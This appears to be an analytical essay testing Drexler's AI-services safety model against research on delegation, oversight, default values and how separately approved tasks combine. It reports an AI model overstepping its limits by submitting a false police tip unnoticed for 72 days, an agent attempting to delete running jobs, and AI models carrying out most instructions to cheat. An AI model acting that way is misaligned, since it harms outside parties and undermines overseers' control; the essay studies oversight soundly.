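| Plan | Hours to clear the city | Cost per winter | Salt per winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | $3.0 million | 900 tonnes |
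| Y | 11 | $2.0 million | 800 tonnes |
| Z | 12 | $2.2 million | 850 tonnes |

Plan Y beats Z on every measure in the comparison, so the adviser can drop Z without knowing how many tonnes of salt an hour is worth. It leaves the choice between X and Y to the manager. But suppose Z is the only plan that also clears the pavements. The comparison doesn't include pavements, so the adviser still drops Z and the manager never hears of it. This leaves out a value, even though the adviser hasn't manipulated anyone.

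Drexler accepts that a neutral adviser, with no interest in persuading anyone, can still propose something that meets the stated goal in a terrible way. He relies on the quality of the options and of their assessment to prevent this. He also expects competition to favour advisers that give people appealing advice, even when that advice harms them.

### An institutional structure for directing AI

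The 2019 report treats these safeguards in separate sections. In later essays, Drexler combines them into one structure, modelled on how human organisations carry out large projects. In an early version, the open agency model, people prompt generative models with goals and get back many different plans, most of which they discard. Other systems criticise the plans, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan with schedules and budgets.

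*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) sets out four roles. Competing AI systems propose plans and critiques. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems. Specialised agents then execute the chosen plan in bounded steps. As they work, other systems review budgets, milestones and regulatory compliance, and report to people, who can change the plan.

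Suppose the council wants to rethink how the city copes with winter over the next ten years. One system proposes more ploughs, another heated bus lanes, and a third closing schools and offices on the worst days. A critic points out that the third plan would leave parents without childcare. The council picks the bus lanes and gives a procurement service a budget and a deadline. In the second year, a monitoring service reports that heating costs are 40% over the forecast, and the council stops after three lanes. The council used its judgment when it set the goal, chose a plan, limited the procurement service and responded to the report.

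The plan covers ten years, but no service had to run that long. In *Role architectures*, Drexler also wants people to carry out plans gradually, limiting the stakes of any one proposal, evaluation or action. The arrangement could then tolerate models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI system to accept correction, doesn't arise when plans provide for their own revision. That is plausible for the parts of a plan that nobody has carried out yet. For example, a council that has built three of four planned bus lanes can cancel the fourth, but it can't recover the money it spent on the first three.

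One general model could fill all four roles. In *Role architectures* Drexler asks why anyone with such a model would give up the transparency of separate roles, when creating another role may take only another prompt. It is harder to tell whether the critics would be independent enough to be useful. He argues that it will be difficult for AI systems to collude against people if there are many of them, they have different histories and opposed objectives, they can communicate only through limited channels, and a single defector can spoil the deception. Copies of one model used as planner and critic don't have different histories, but developers can still arrange the other conditions.

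Copies of a model can also fail together without colluding. If neither the planner nor the critic thinks of pavements, the council won't hear about them, and there is no deception for a defector to expose. A critic with different training might help, but limiting communication between the planner and the critic wouldn't.

Drexler's claims for this structure vary in strength. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a reader's guide to the recent essays, explains that he mainly wants readers to see what AI systems people could build, and is not quite predicting how people will build them or prescribing how they should. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, an issue of an AI newsletter, similarly presents Drexler's work as a reason to think about the institutions that direct AI. But in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which revisits the 2019 report, Drexler goes further and judges powerful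 unitary agents "strictly riskier and more difficult" to develop than equally capable systems with separate roles.

Even if Drexler is right about that comparison, the structure carries out the judgment of whoever is in charge, good or bad. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* acknowledges that the people who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. A council that doesn't care about pedestrians could fill all four roles exactly as he recommends and get a plan that clears the roads very efficiently but leaves out pedestrians' needs.

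## What people decide and leave undecided when they delegate to AI

Drexler's arrangements give people many chances to exercise judgment, and premise 2 requires people to take those chances. Researchers can now check whether they do, because people delegate a great deal of work to AI agents and the companies that run them keep records. Most of the evidence concerns programming, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic earns more when people trust agents with more work, so its reassuring findings deserve more caution than those that go against its interests.

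### Choosing what to do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

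This is close to the division of labour Drexler hoped for, in which people decide what is worth doing and services work out how. It also takes few prompts from the user, about four in a typical session, and each sets off around ten actions.

Claude made the other 30% of planning decisions, and some of those involve value judgments. If an agent planning snowplough routes decides that the job is finished when the routes pass a speed test, it has also decided to leave out the pavements. Claude sometimes does more work per prompt when people decide less. In sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about eight where users kept control of execution.

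But a long run of unsupervised work can be a sign of expertise rather than neglect. Prompts from people who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions each, while prompts from novices set off about five. One example in the study is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and so puts a lot of judgment into one instruction. Expertise also helped people get what they wanted. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions at intermediate level or above.

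These figures have a limitation that also matters for premise 3. A model can attribute a decision only if that decision appears in the transcript. If neither the user nor Claude thought of pavements, the transcript contains no decision about them, and the session can look like one in which the user decided nearly everything.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

A person who has chosen a task still has to say what it involves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues examined what happens to honesty when people delegate a task to another person or a machine. They ran 13 experiments, most of them built on a game in which a participant rolls a die in private, reports the result, and earns as many cents as the number reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person would expect to earn about 35 cents, while someone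 who reports a 6 every time earns 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting.

| Way of reporting | What participants did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported the ten rolls themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Told a machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | About 50% |
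| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the three delegation groups choose whether to delegate or report themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as before. The share who delegated was about the same for rules, examples and goals, although the researchers had expected it to be higher when a vaguer method gave people some deniability. People apparently didn't delegate to get that deniability, though many took advantage of it.

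Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that cheating feels less wrong when people don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out the lie, instead of writing a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Participants probably weren't just confused about what the machine would do, because in a separate check on the example sets, the most common expectation about its behaviour was accurate for each set. Part of the difference could come from the options, since a dial with seven settings offers more ways to be slightly dishonest than a choice of three datasets. But the main findings also hold when the researchers compare the die rolls that people or machines reported.

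This is a worse problem for premise 2 than forgetfulness. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so those with the dial were presumably about as honest as those who reported in person, 95% of whom told the truth. Most of them valued honesty and would have acted on it themselves, but they didn't pass it on to the machine. The gap is systematic, since only about fifteen in a hundred principals with a dial would ask for honesty.

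But the dial is an unusual way to give instructions. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model, and only about a quarter asked for cheating, close to the result for explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a later experiment on tax evasion, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they found a small difference. On average, people wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%.

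Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language, so the figure of a quarter is probably the better guide to everyday use. But a sentence or two can specify the die game completely, and nobody can specify a city's winter transport that way. An instruction like "get more people to work on time" is much closer to setting a goal on a dial than to giving a rule for each roll. The stakes in the game were also a few cents, and it isn't clear whether larger sums would make people more careful or more tempted.

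Human agents were less likely than AI models to follow instructions to cheat. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions in the die game and paid them more if they complied. Across the die game and the tax experiment, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures are out of date.

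The argument for AI services relies on the judgment of the people who choose, specify and correct tasks, but it omits another source of values, the judgment of the people who carried out those tasks before automation replaced them. A clerk may refuse a manager's order to falsify a report, and an organisation run by a careless or dishonest manager may still behave tolerably because enough clerks refuse such orders.

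A developer can try to restore some of that reluctance. Köbis and colleagues tested three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting die rolls. They placed each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best in both experiments. They found this discouraging because someone would have to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a separate ban for it. The general reminder would be much easier to use everywhere, but it was less effective.

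Principals may also undo such efforts when they choose between services. In an additional study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose among several agents after seeing each agent's past reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

### Approving and interrupting

If the choice and the instructions leave something out, people can still catch the mistake while the work is under way. Until recently, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. When Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time, which suggests that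 they read plans much more carefully than individual commands.

Anthropic then tested how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while a separate classifier that automatically reviews each action before it happens blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, a decline that *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

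The testers weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful if they had been. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. If people's mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same things. If so, adding a tired human reviewer to a good automated one achieves very little.

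As people gain experience with agents, they let them run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a person's messages), while experienced users did so in around 9%.

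Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This roughly matches Drexler's distinction between participation and monitoring, and supports his view. But it is hard to know whether people step in over the right things. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% came because the person wanted to change the requirements. None of the five most common reasons, which account for 68% of the interruptions, is concern about the effect on other people.

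Programmers may seldom need to worry about other people when they fix a broken test. But people also supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Anthropic studied individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It notes that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. It also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, so there would be time to correct most mistakes if somebody found them.

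The agent now initiates some of the correction. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35% of its stops, the purpose was to offer a choice between approaches. This resembles Drexler's rule for when a service should consult people, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

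In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual subscribers and small teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Actions that the classifier labels safe go ahead without asking the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach, and after three blocks in a row it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

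On this evidence, the change probably makes people safer. It also means that premise 2 no longer describes how people use these agents, if it ever did. People supply judgment about plans and goals, and occasionally during the work, but most of the judgment about single actions comes from a classifier. This matters because single actions can be consequential. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an attempt, late in a long session, to shut down processes and delete running jobs on hundreds of processors.

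### A correction that came late

A Claude model sent a false tip to the police while nobody was approving its individual actions. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model filled in the form as if it were someone who might know something about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

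The model's instructions, written with side effects in mind, forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. So the incident required no bad intentions, only an incomplete list of prohibitions, as in Soares's cancer example.

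Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police could not have complained earlier because they did not know anything had happened. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that this and the other cases it describes had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair, since no detective acted on the tip. But a spam filter prevented the harm, and Anthropic's correction came far too late to prevent it.

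Anthropic's correction was eventually thorough. It stopped the automated process that had produced the tip, then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A single incident can't establish how often mistakes go unnoticed for months. A company testing its own model may also watch more closely than most customers do, or less closely than a customer whose own money is at stake. But the incident does show that the ability to correct a service does little to help people outside the arrangement if the principal isn't watching.

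### Where default values come from

When a principal leaves something undecided, the model still has to do something. The instructions for the example tasks didn't mention forms, and the model submitted one. A better default would have made it stop. Defaults come partly from rules developers write and partly from tendencies models acquire in training.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It combines a few rules that nobody outside OpenAI can change with a larger set of defaults that users or businesses can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the one with higher authority when two conflict. For example, a model should refuse to help build a bomb, no matter who asks. But a user's request to be made fun of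 generally outranks a default policy against abuse.

*OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the order of authority as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI sets the root rules. A "developer" is a business that builds a product on the model, such as a bank with a chatbot. The bank's customer comes last, although the customer may well think the chatbot works for them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude uses a similar order. It names Anthropic, the businesses it calls operators, and users as Claude's principals, and generally gives them trust in that order, though the ranking isn't strict.

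The word "principal" covers several parties with unequal authority. A user can decide a great deal within the limits a business sets, and the business can do the same within the limits the model's developer sets. In Drexler's account, many people direct many services, and no party is in the position of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose instructions apply to every task.

Developers also train models to follow such rules. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic has trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, stories in which AI systems behave admirably under stress, and thousands of new scenarios that depict ethical choices. This combination worked better than demonstrations of good behaviour alone. Models pick up other habits from the text they learn from or from the ratings people give their answers, and nobody may have written those habits down.

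Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied which values a model expresses in ordinary use. They started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on fact. They had a Claude model label the values in each conversation, counting as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence the answer. If somebody complained that their job didn't match their skills and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

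The researchers found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers, with at least one appearing in 98.6% of the conversations. Users stated no values of their own in 54.9%. Huang and colleagues point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because they counted even values Claude only implied but counted users' values only when users stated them. Someone who asks for help with a wedding speech cares about something, even if they don't say what. Still, a service can follow only stated values without guessing, and in more than half of these conversations users stated none.

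Claude's values were also more uniform than its users'. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, while the most common human value, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8%. Claude still adapted to people, often repeating values they expressed and raising different values in different settings, such as healthy boundaries in advice about relationships. It strongly resisted people's values in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. The conversations were with older Claude models, and the model that labelled the values came from the same family as them, so it may have overlooked values common to both.

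Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same model to sort job applications, and 100 of them tell it how to treat a gap in someone's employment history. The other 900 give no instruction, so the model uses its default. That makes at most 101 independent judgments about employment gaps, and one of them, the default, applies at 90% of the companies. If the default wrongly penalizes gaps, people who took time off to look after a parent will lose out at all 900 companies.

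Some of the values in AI services therefore come from the few companies that build the leading models. This changes the argument that having many principals makes a broad account of human values unnecessary. If principals often say little, somebody has to give the model good standards for what they leave out, across an enormous variety of tasks. Setting those standards is still easier than value loading, but it involves some of the same work, and a small number of organisations have to do it well.

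### In defence of defaults

A good reply to this worry is that defaults may do better than the people they stand in for. The clearest example is that Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the people with authority to refuse them did. Drexler's approval models are meant to help forgetful principals in much the same way.

Defaults can also carry norms that nearly everyone shares. Huang and colleagues compared their list of Claude's values with two established lists of human values, by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, and found an equivalent for every value on either list. That doesn't show that Claude gives these values the right weight. But most people want a service not to lie to the police, and principals shouldn't each have to write this down. Human employees also bring such defaults to work without instructions, as when a clerk refuses to falsify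 a report.

People can also override many of the defaults. A company can ask for employment gaps to be treated generously, and Claude Code's users can add their own list of actions that the classifier must never approve. The evidence on how people use this freedom is mixed. Before the automated check became the default, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about commands. They overrode this default to be interrupted less, which removed a safeguard without expressing any further view about what the agent should do.

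People also have to know that a default exists before they can override it. If asked, the 900 companies might well disagree with how the model treats employment gaps, and some would probably be embarrassed by it. Developers could help by having services report the important assumptions they made, as Claude Code already does when it stops to offer a choice between approaches. Principals could then decide some of these matters themselves, but not all of them, because they would give little attention to a report that listed every assumption behind a thousand job applications, just as they give little to the fiftieth permission request.

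The reply is therefore strongest for norms that hardly anyone disputes, such as honesty towards the police, and for hazards that a classifier can recognise. It is weaker for questions that reasonable people disagree about, such as how much an employment gap should count, because people then get one side's answer by default without having chosen it. Published rules such as OpenAI's at least let outsiders see and dispute some of these choices, which they can't do with a habit that nobody has noticed.

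## Whether separately approved tasks add up to an acceptable whole

Even if every principal read the plans, gave full instructions and wanted nothing at anyone else's expense, Premise 3 would still require their separate decisions to add up to an acceptable whole. The combined result can be unacceptable because some principals profit from harming others or because of effects nobody foresaw, but it can also be unacceptable without either. A hospital is a fair test of this because the people who work there mostly want the same thing.

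### Which errors cancel

Much of people's trust in large groups comes from averaging. If a hospital asks 1,000 staff how many beds it will need in January, some will guess too high and others too low, and the average may be better than almost any single guess.

How much better depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error, which measures how widely the errors scatter, and let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the sum of *n* errors has *n* terms of σ², one for each person, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each person paired with each other person. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

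σ²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If the errors of the 1,000 staff are unrelated, only a thousandth of the variance remains. If *r* is 0.1, about a tenth remains, so the 1,000 guesses are worth about ten independent ones, and asking a million people would hardly reduce the variance further. The formula also covers only scatter. If everyone guesses 40 beds too low because they remember last year's mild winter, the average is also 40 beds too low, however many people the hospital asks.

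People increasingly form such judgments with help from AI models, whose errors seem to be much more alike than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people in a crowd. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts leaves about 85% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a thousand would still leave 77%. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove this shared bias.

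This comparison may exaggerate the difference between models and people. Spiro measured each error against what happened, so part of the correlation comes from luck that all forecasters share. Two people who both say 50% before a coin toss will have identical errors, though neither made a mistake. The models are also old. Spiro looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters and found none, but the test was too weak to rule out a small effect.

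Exam questions give cleaner evidence, since each has a right answer that a model could have known. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. So if many principals take advice from a few leading models, they may lose some of the independence that makes a crowd useful.

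All of this assumes that everyone is answering the same question, but the principals of different services usually aren't. The head of pharmacy approves a service that checks prescriptions, and the head of surgery approves one that schedules operations. Their judgments can't be averaged, because good judgment about prescriptions doesn't correct a mistake about operations.

The effects can still add up. Suppose 100 teams in the hospital each approve a service that needs some of a ward nurse's time, perhaps to read an alert or confirm a dose, and each team misjudges that time by about a minute per shift. If the misjudgments are independent and as often too high as too low, the total will typically be off by about ten minutes. If the correlation between any two teams' misjudgments is 0.1, the total will typically be off by about 33 minutes. If every team underestimates by a minute, the nurse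 loses 100 minutes a shift that nobody planned for. More principals make the result worse here because a shared bias grows with every decision when the effects are added, whereas it would stay the same size if they were averaged.

### Approving two services but not the combination

Perfect estimates wouldn't solve the problem either, because people can approve of one thing and object to having it together with another.

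Suppose three board members, a surgeon, a nurse and a family doctor, vote on two AI services. One picks out patients who could go home sooner, which frees beds. The other replaces nurses' home visits with automated phone calls, which frees nurses' time. The surgeon wants both. The nurse wants only early discharge, and counts on home visits to catch anyone who gets worse. The family doctor wants only the phone calls, because patients who stay in hospital until they are well don't need visits.

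| | Early discharge | Phone calls instead of visits | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Family doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The hospital's three board members approve each service by two votes to one. Although each member voted sensibly and consistently, the hospital now sends patients home early with no nurse to check on them, which two of the three oppose.

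List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use a table with this pattern to introduce a general theorem. They prove that no method of turning individual judgments into a group judgment can meet all their requirements. The group judgment must be complete and consistent, and must include whatever logically follows from it. The method must work for any mixture of individually rational views and treat all people alike. It must also treat all propositions alike, so that the verdict on each depends only on who supports it.

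The hospital's table is enough to show why in the case of three people. "Early discharge", "phone calls" and "not both" each have two supporters, so a method that treats all people alike and all propositions alike has to accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction. Rejecting them all is too, because rejecting "not both" means accepting both services, and the group has rejected each one.

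The result can be more lopsided than in the hospital example. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each employee doubts a different one of the three points in its favour, so each point has majority support, but nobody supports the sacrifice. Similarly, a board could approve each of three services by two votes to one even though no member wanted all three.

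The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. If people's views line up from left to right on every question, majority voting gives consistent results for any odd number of voters. Groups can also protect themselves against inconsistency, though each safeguard has a drawback. They can require a very large majority, but the safe threshold rises with the number of questions. For 40 services and one question about having them all, it is more than 40 out of every 41 voters. They can give somebody authority to resolve contradictions, as List and Pettit think many companies implicitly do with their directors. Or they can vote on certain questions and let those answers determine the rest. If the board votes first on whether to have both services, it votes no and then has to choose between them.

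A board can use the last two remedies only if someone has noticed that the services are connected. In Drexler's model there may be no board and no vote. The nurse approves early discharge for the wards, and the family doctor approves phone calls for patients at home. Neither wants the combination, but patients get it, and either would probably have objected if asked.

### Small choices that close off an option

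People choosing between two services usually assume that the one they turn down will still be there next time. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn used the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" for what can happen when many people make that assumption.

Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to continue, and it closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers.

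The travellers decided only how to make one trip at a time. No single ticket would have saved the line, so they could reasonably ignore its future. The railway then decided that future based on the sum of their choices. Kahn argued that people's choices can bring about an outcome they would not have voted for.

As a test, Kahn also proposed asking how much each person would have pledged every year to keep the train available. Suppose 2,000 travellers each spend $20 a year on tickets but would have pledged $30 to have the train there when it snowed. The railway receives $40,000 for something worth $60,000 to them. If the line costs $50,000 a year to run, it closes even though its passengers would have paid enough to keep it open.

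Kahn's evidence that people would have pledged more than they spent was mainly introspection, and it is easy to pledge money after the line has closed. If the line had cost $70,000, closing it would have been right, however much people missed it. So the travellers' dismay doesn't prove the outcome was bad. But ticket sales couldn't show whether the line should have closed, because they left out what the train was worth on the days people didn't take it.

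AI services, even Drexler's model case of translation, could have the same effect while working exactly as intended. Suppose the hospital's doctors use an AI translator for routine appointments and call a human interpreter only when they have to give bad news or calm a frightened patient. After two years the interpreters have too little work, and a manager closes their office. Every translation was accurate and every doctor's choice was sensible, but the doctors no longer have interpreters for the conversations where they most wanted them. A good manager would have asked the doctors first, even though the booking figures alone gave no reason to.

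### No objective for the whole

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) diagrammed Drexler's model and several other proposals for safe AI in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. In their diagrams, a square stands for a decision, a diamond for something a decision-maker tries to maximise, and an arrow for a causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the decision-maker has when choosing.

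In the diagram of AI services, each service has its own decisions (squares) and utilities (diamonds), and one service's output can be another's input. The system as a whole has no utility of its own. Everitt and colleagues comment that the services can be viewed as a collection of agents, but that the overall system doesn't naturally fit an agent-centred view.

A similar drawing of the hospital might have one diamond for beds freed and another for calls completed. Both services affect whether a patient who gets worse at home receives help in time, but neither diamond depends on it. A drawing can't prove that real systems lack an overall objective, and Everitt and colleagues' simple one leaves out the people who commission the services. But it does show that someone would have to add a decision-maker whose objective depends on the combined result, with dotted arrows from the services and solid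 arrows back to them.

Drexler regards the lack of a common objective as an advantage. He devotes a section of the 2019 report to disputing the assumption, then common in AI safety, that a group of rational AI systems would in effect be one powerful agent. The background is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of rationality acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome.

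Drexler answers that a service can meet these conditions without having any broad aims. A system that acts only once, for example, can't make inconsistent choices. Even if every service maximises a utility function, the group need not. There is "no canonical way to aggregate utilities over agents", and rational agents may fail to reach even a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. He adds that a client can consult one service and then its competitor. Treating the two services as a single agent assumes that the client can't do this.

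These are good reasons to doubt that a collection of services must turn into one agent. They make it less likely that the hospital will end up with a system that pursues the wrong goal for the whole institution through every department and has a reason to resist correction. But if the services have no goal for the whole institution, they aren't pursuing a good one either. Drexler's own point about Pareto optimality implies that every department could be worse off than under some other arrangement, even if each service did its job perfectly. He accepts that his model by no means guarantees favourable outcomes for the world, even when people apply it with good intentions.

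The services also may not stay separate. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, cite Drexler's model as a precedent for their own, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of more limited agents. They think such a network might act as a group agent, much as a corporation does, with motives distinct from those of its members. This is compatible with Drexler's model, since he claims only that services *need not* form a single agent. The system as a whole would then have an objective that no person had chosen.

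### Principals for the whole

One could reply that people already have the job of overseeing the combined result of separately approved tasks. Hospital directors, city planners, regulators and legislators are principals too, and Drexler's cancer example included several of them.

This works very well for some totals. The director could limit the AI services to a combined 30 minutes of a nurse's shift. Any team that wanted another alert would have to fit it within that limit, and nobody would need to review 100 services at once. A legislature does much the same when it fixes total spending before dividing up the money. The director also doesn't need a complete theory of what a hospital is for. People can often recognise an unacceptable total when they see it, which is much easier than value loading.

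Human principals do have to see what the tasks add up to, however. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that overseers of a large market of AI agents would need a permanent identity for every agent, tied to a legal owner; tamper-proof records that let them trace a harmful result back through a long chain of agents to the decision that caused it; and live indicators of risk across the whole system. Checking agents one at a time isn't a substitute. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a separate proposal for governing economies of AI agents, acknowledges that every agent could pass its own alignment audit while no audit captured what the agents could do together.

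Many of the warning signs that Tomašev and colleagues suggest are meant to detect sudden trouble, such as a jump in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of computing power. Neither would change when patients started going home early to automated phone calls. To detect a problem there, the director would have to count the patients who come back as emergencies, and somebody would have to decide in advance that this number mattered. Similarly, fewer bookings for the interpreters look like a saving unless someone already values having them in reserve.

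Combinations are harder still because a hospital with 100 services has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many for any committee to discuss. An approval model could pick out a few that people would probably object to and bring them to the director, provided that it didn't miss the same problems as the other services. Tomašev and colleagues rely on several layers of defence, which they note provide robust protection if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. The evidence on shared errors among models suggests that keeping those failures uncorrelated will take deliberate effort.

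Overseers also need some control over the activity they monitor. Tomašev and colleagues propose tools such as charges for using up shared resources, limits on which data and tools an agent can reach, and circuit breakers that slow or halt activity, first for a few agents and then for the whole market if necessary. A halt has to cover any work that an agent has passed on to others. These tools are designed for future markets of agents and haven't been tested at scale, and Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people could check every consequential action if there were too many.

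Timing also matters. The director can stop the phone calls immediately, but can't send out nurses who found other jobs after the home visits ended. In cases like this one and the railway, somebody has to consider the combined effect of the approvals while the alternative still exists. The director might approve the phone calls for six months and keep the visiting nurses on the payroll during that time. That costs money, and a team looking only at its own service would have little reason to spend it.

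A director's authority also covers only their own hospital. If ten hospitals discharge patients early, family doctors across the region may have more sick people than they can see, and no hospital director is responsible for that combined effect. A regional health authority might be, if the region has one and it receives figures from all ten. For each combined effect that matters, premise 3 requires someone who can see it and has enough power to act on it. Where no such person exists, there is a systematic gap.

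## Principals with short time horizons

A regional health authority may have figures from all ten hospitals and the power to act on them, but still ignore a problem that will arise after its board's term ends. People call such principals myopic, but they use the word for several different things, and a service that treated those things alike would serve some principals badly.

### Three kinds of myopia

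Some people give later outcomes less weight. A woman of 78 may spend her savings on a trip to Patagonia instead of leaving them to grow for another ten years. If she would have made the same choice last year, and still endorses it after thinking it over, she hasn't made a mistake. A travel service that quietly steered her towards a cheaper trip would be imposing its own values on her. But she is entitled to discount only future harm to herself, not harm to others, including people who will live later and have no vote.

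Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. Someone may resolve every Sunday to stop watching videos at midnight, then watch until two on most weeknights. Staying up is an error by his own standards, because he decided against it beforehand and regrets it in the morning.

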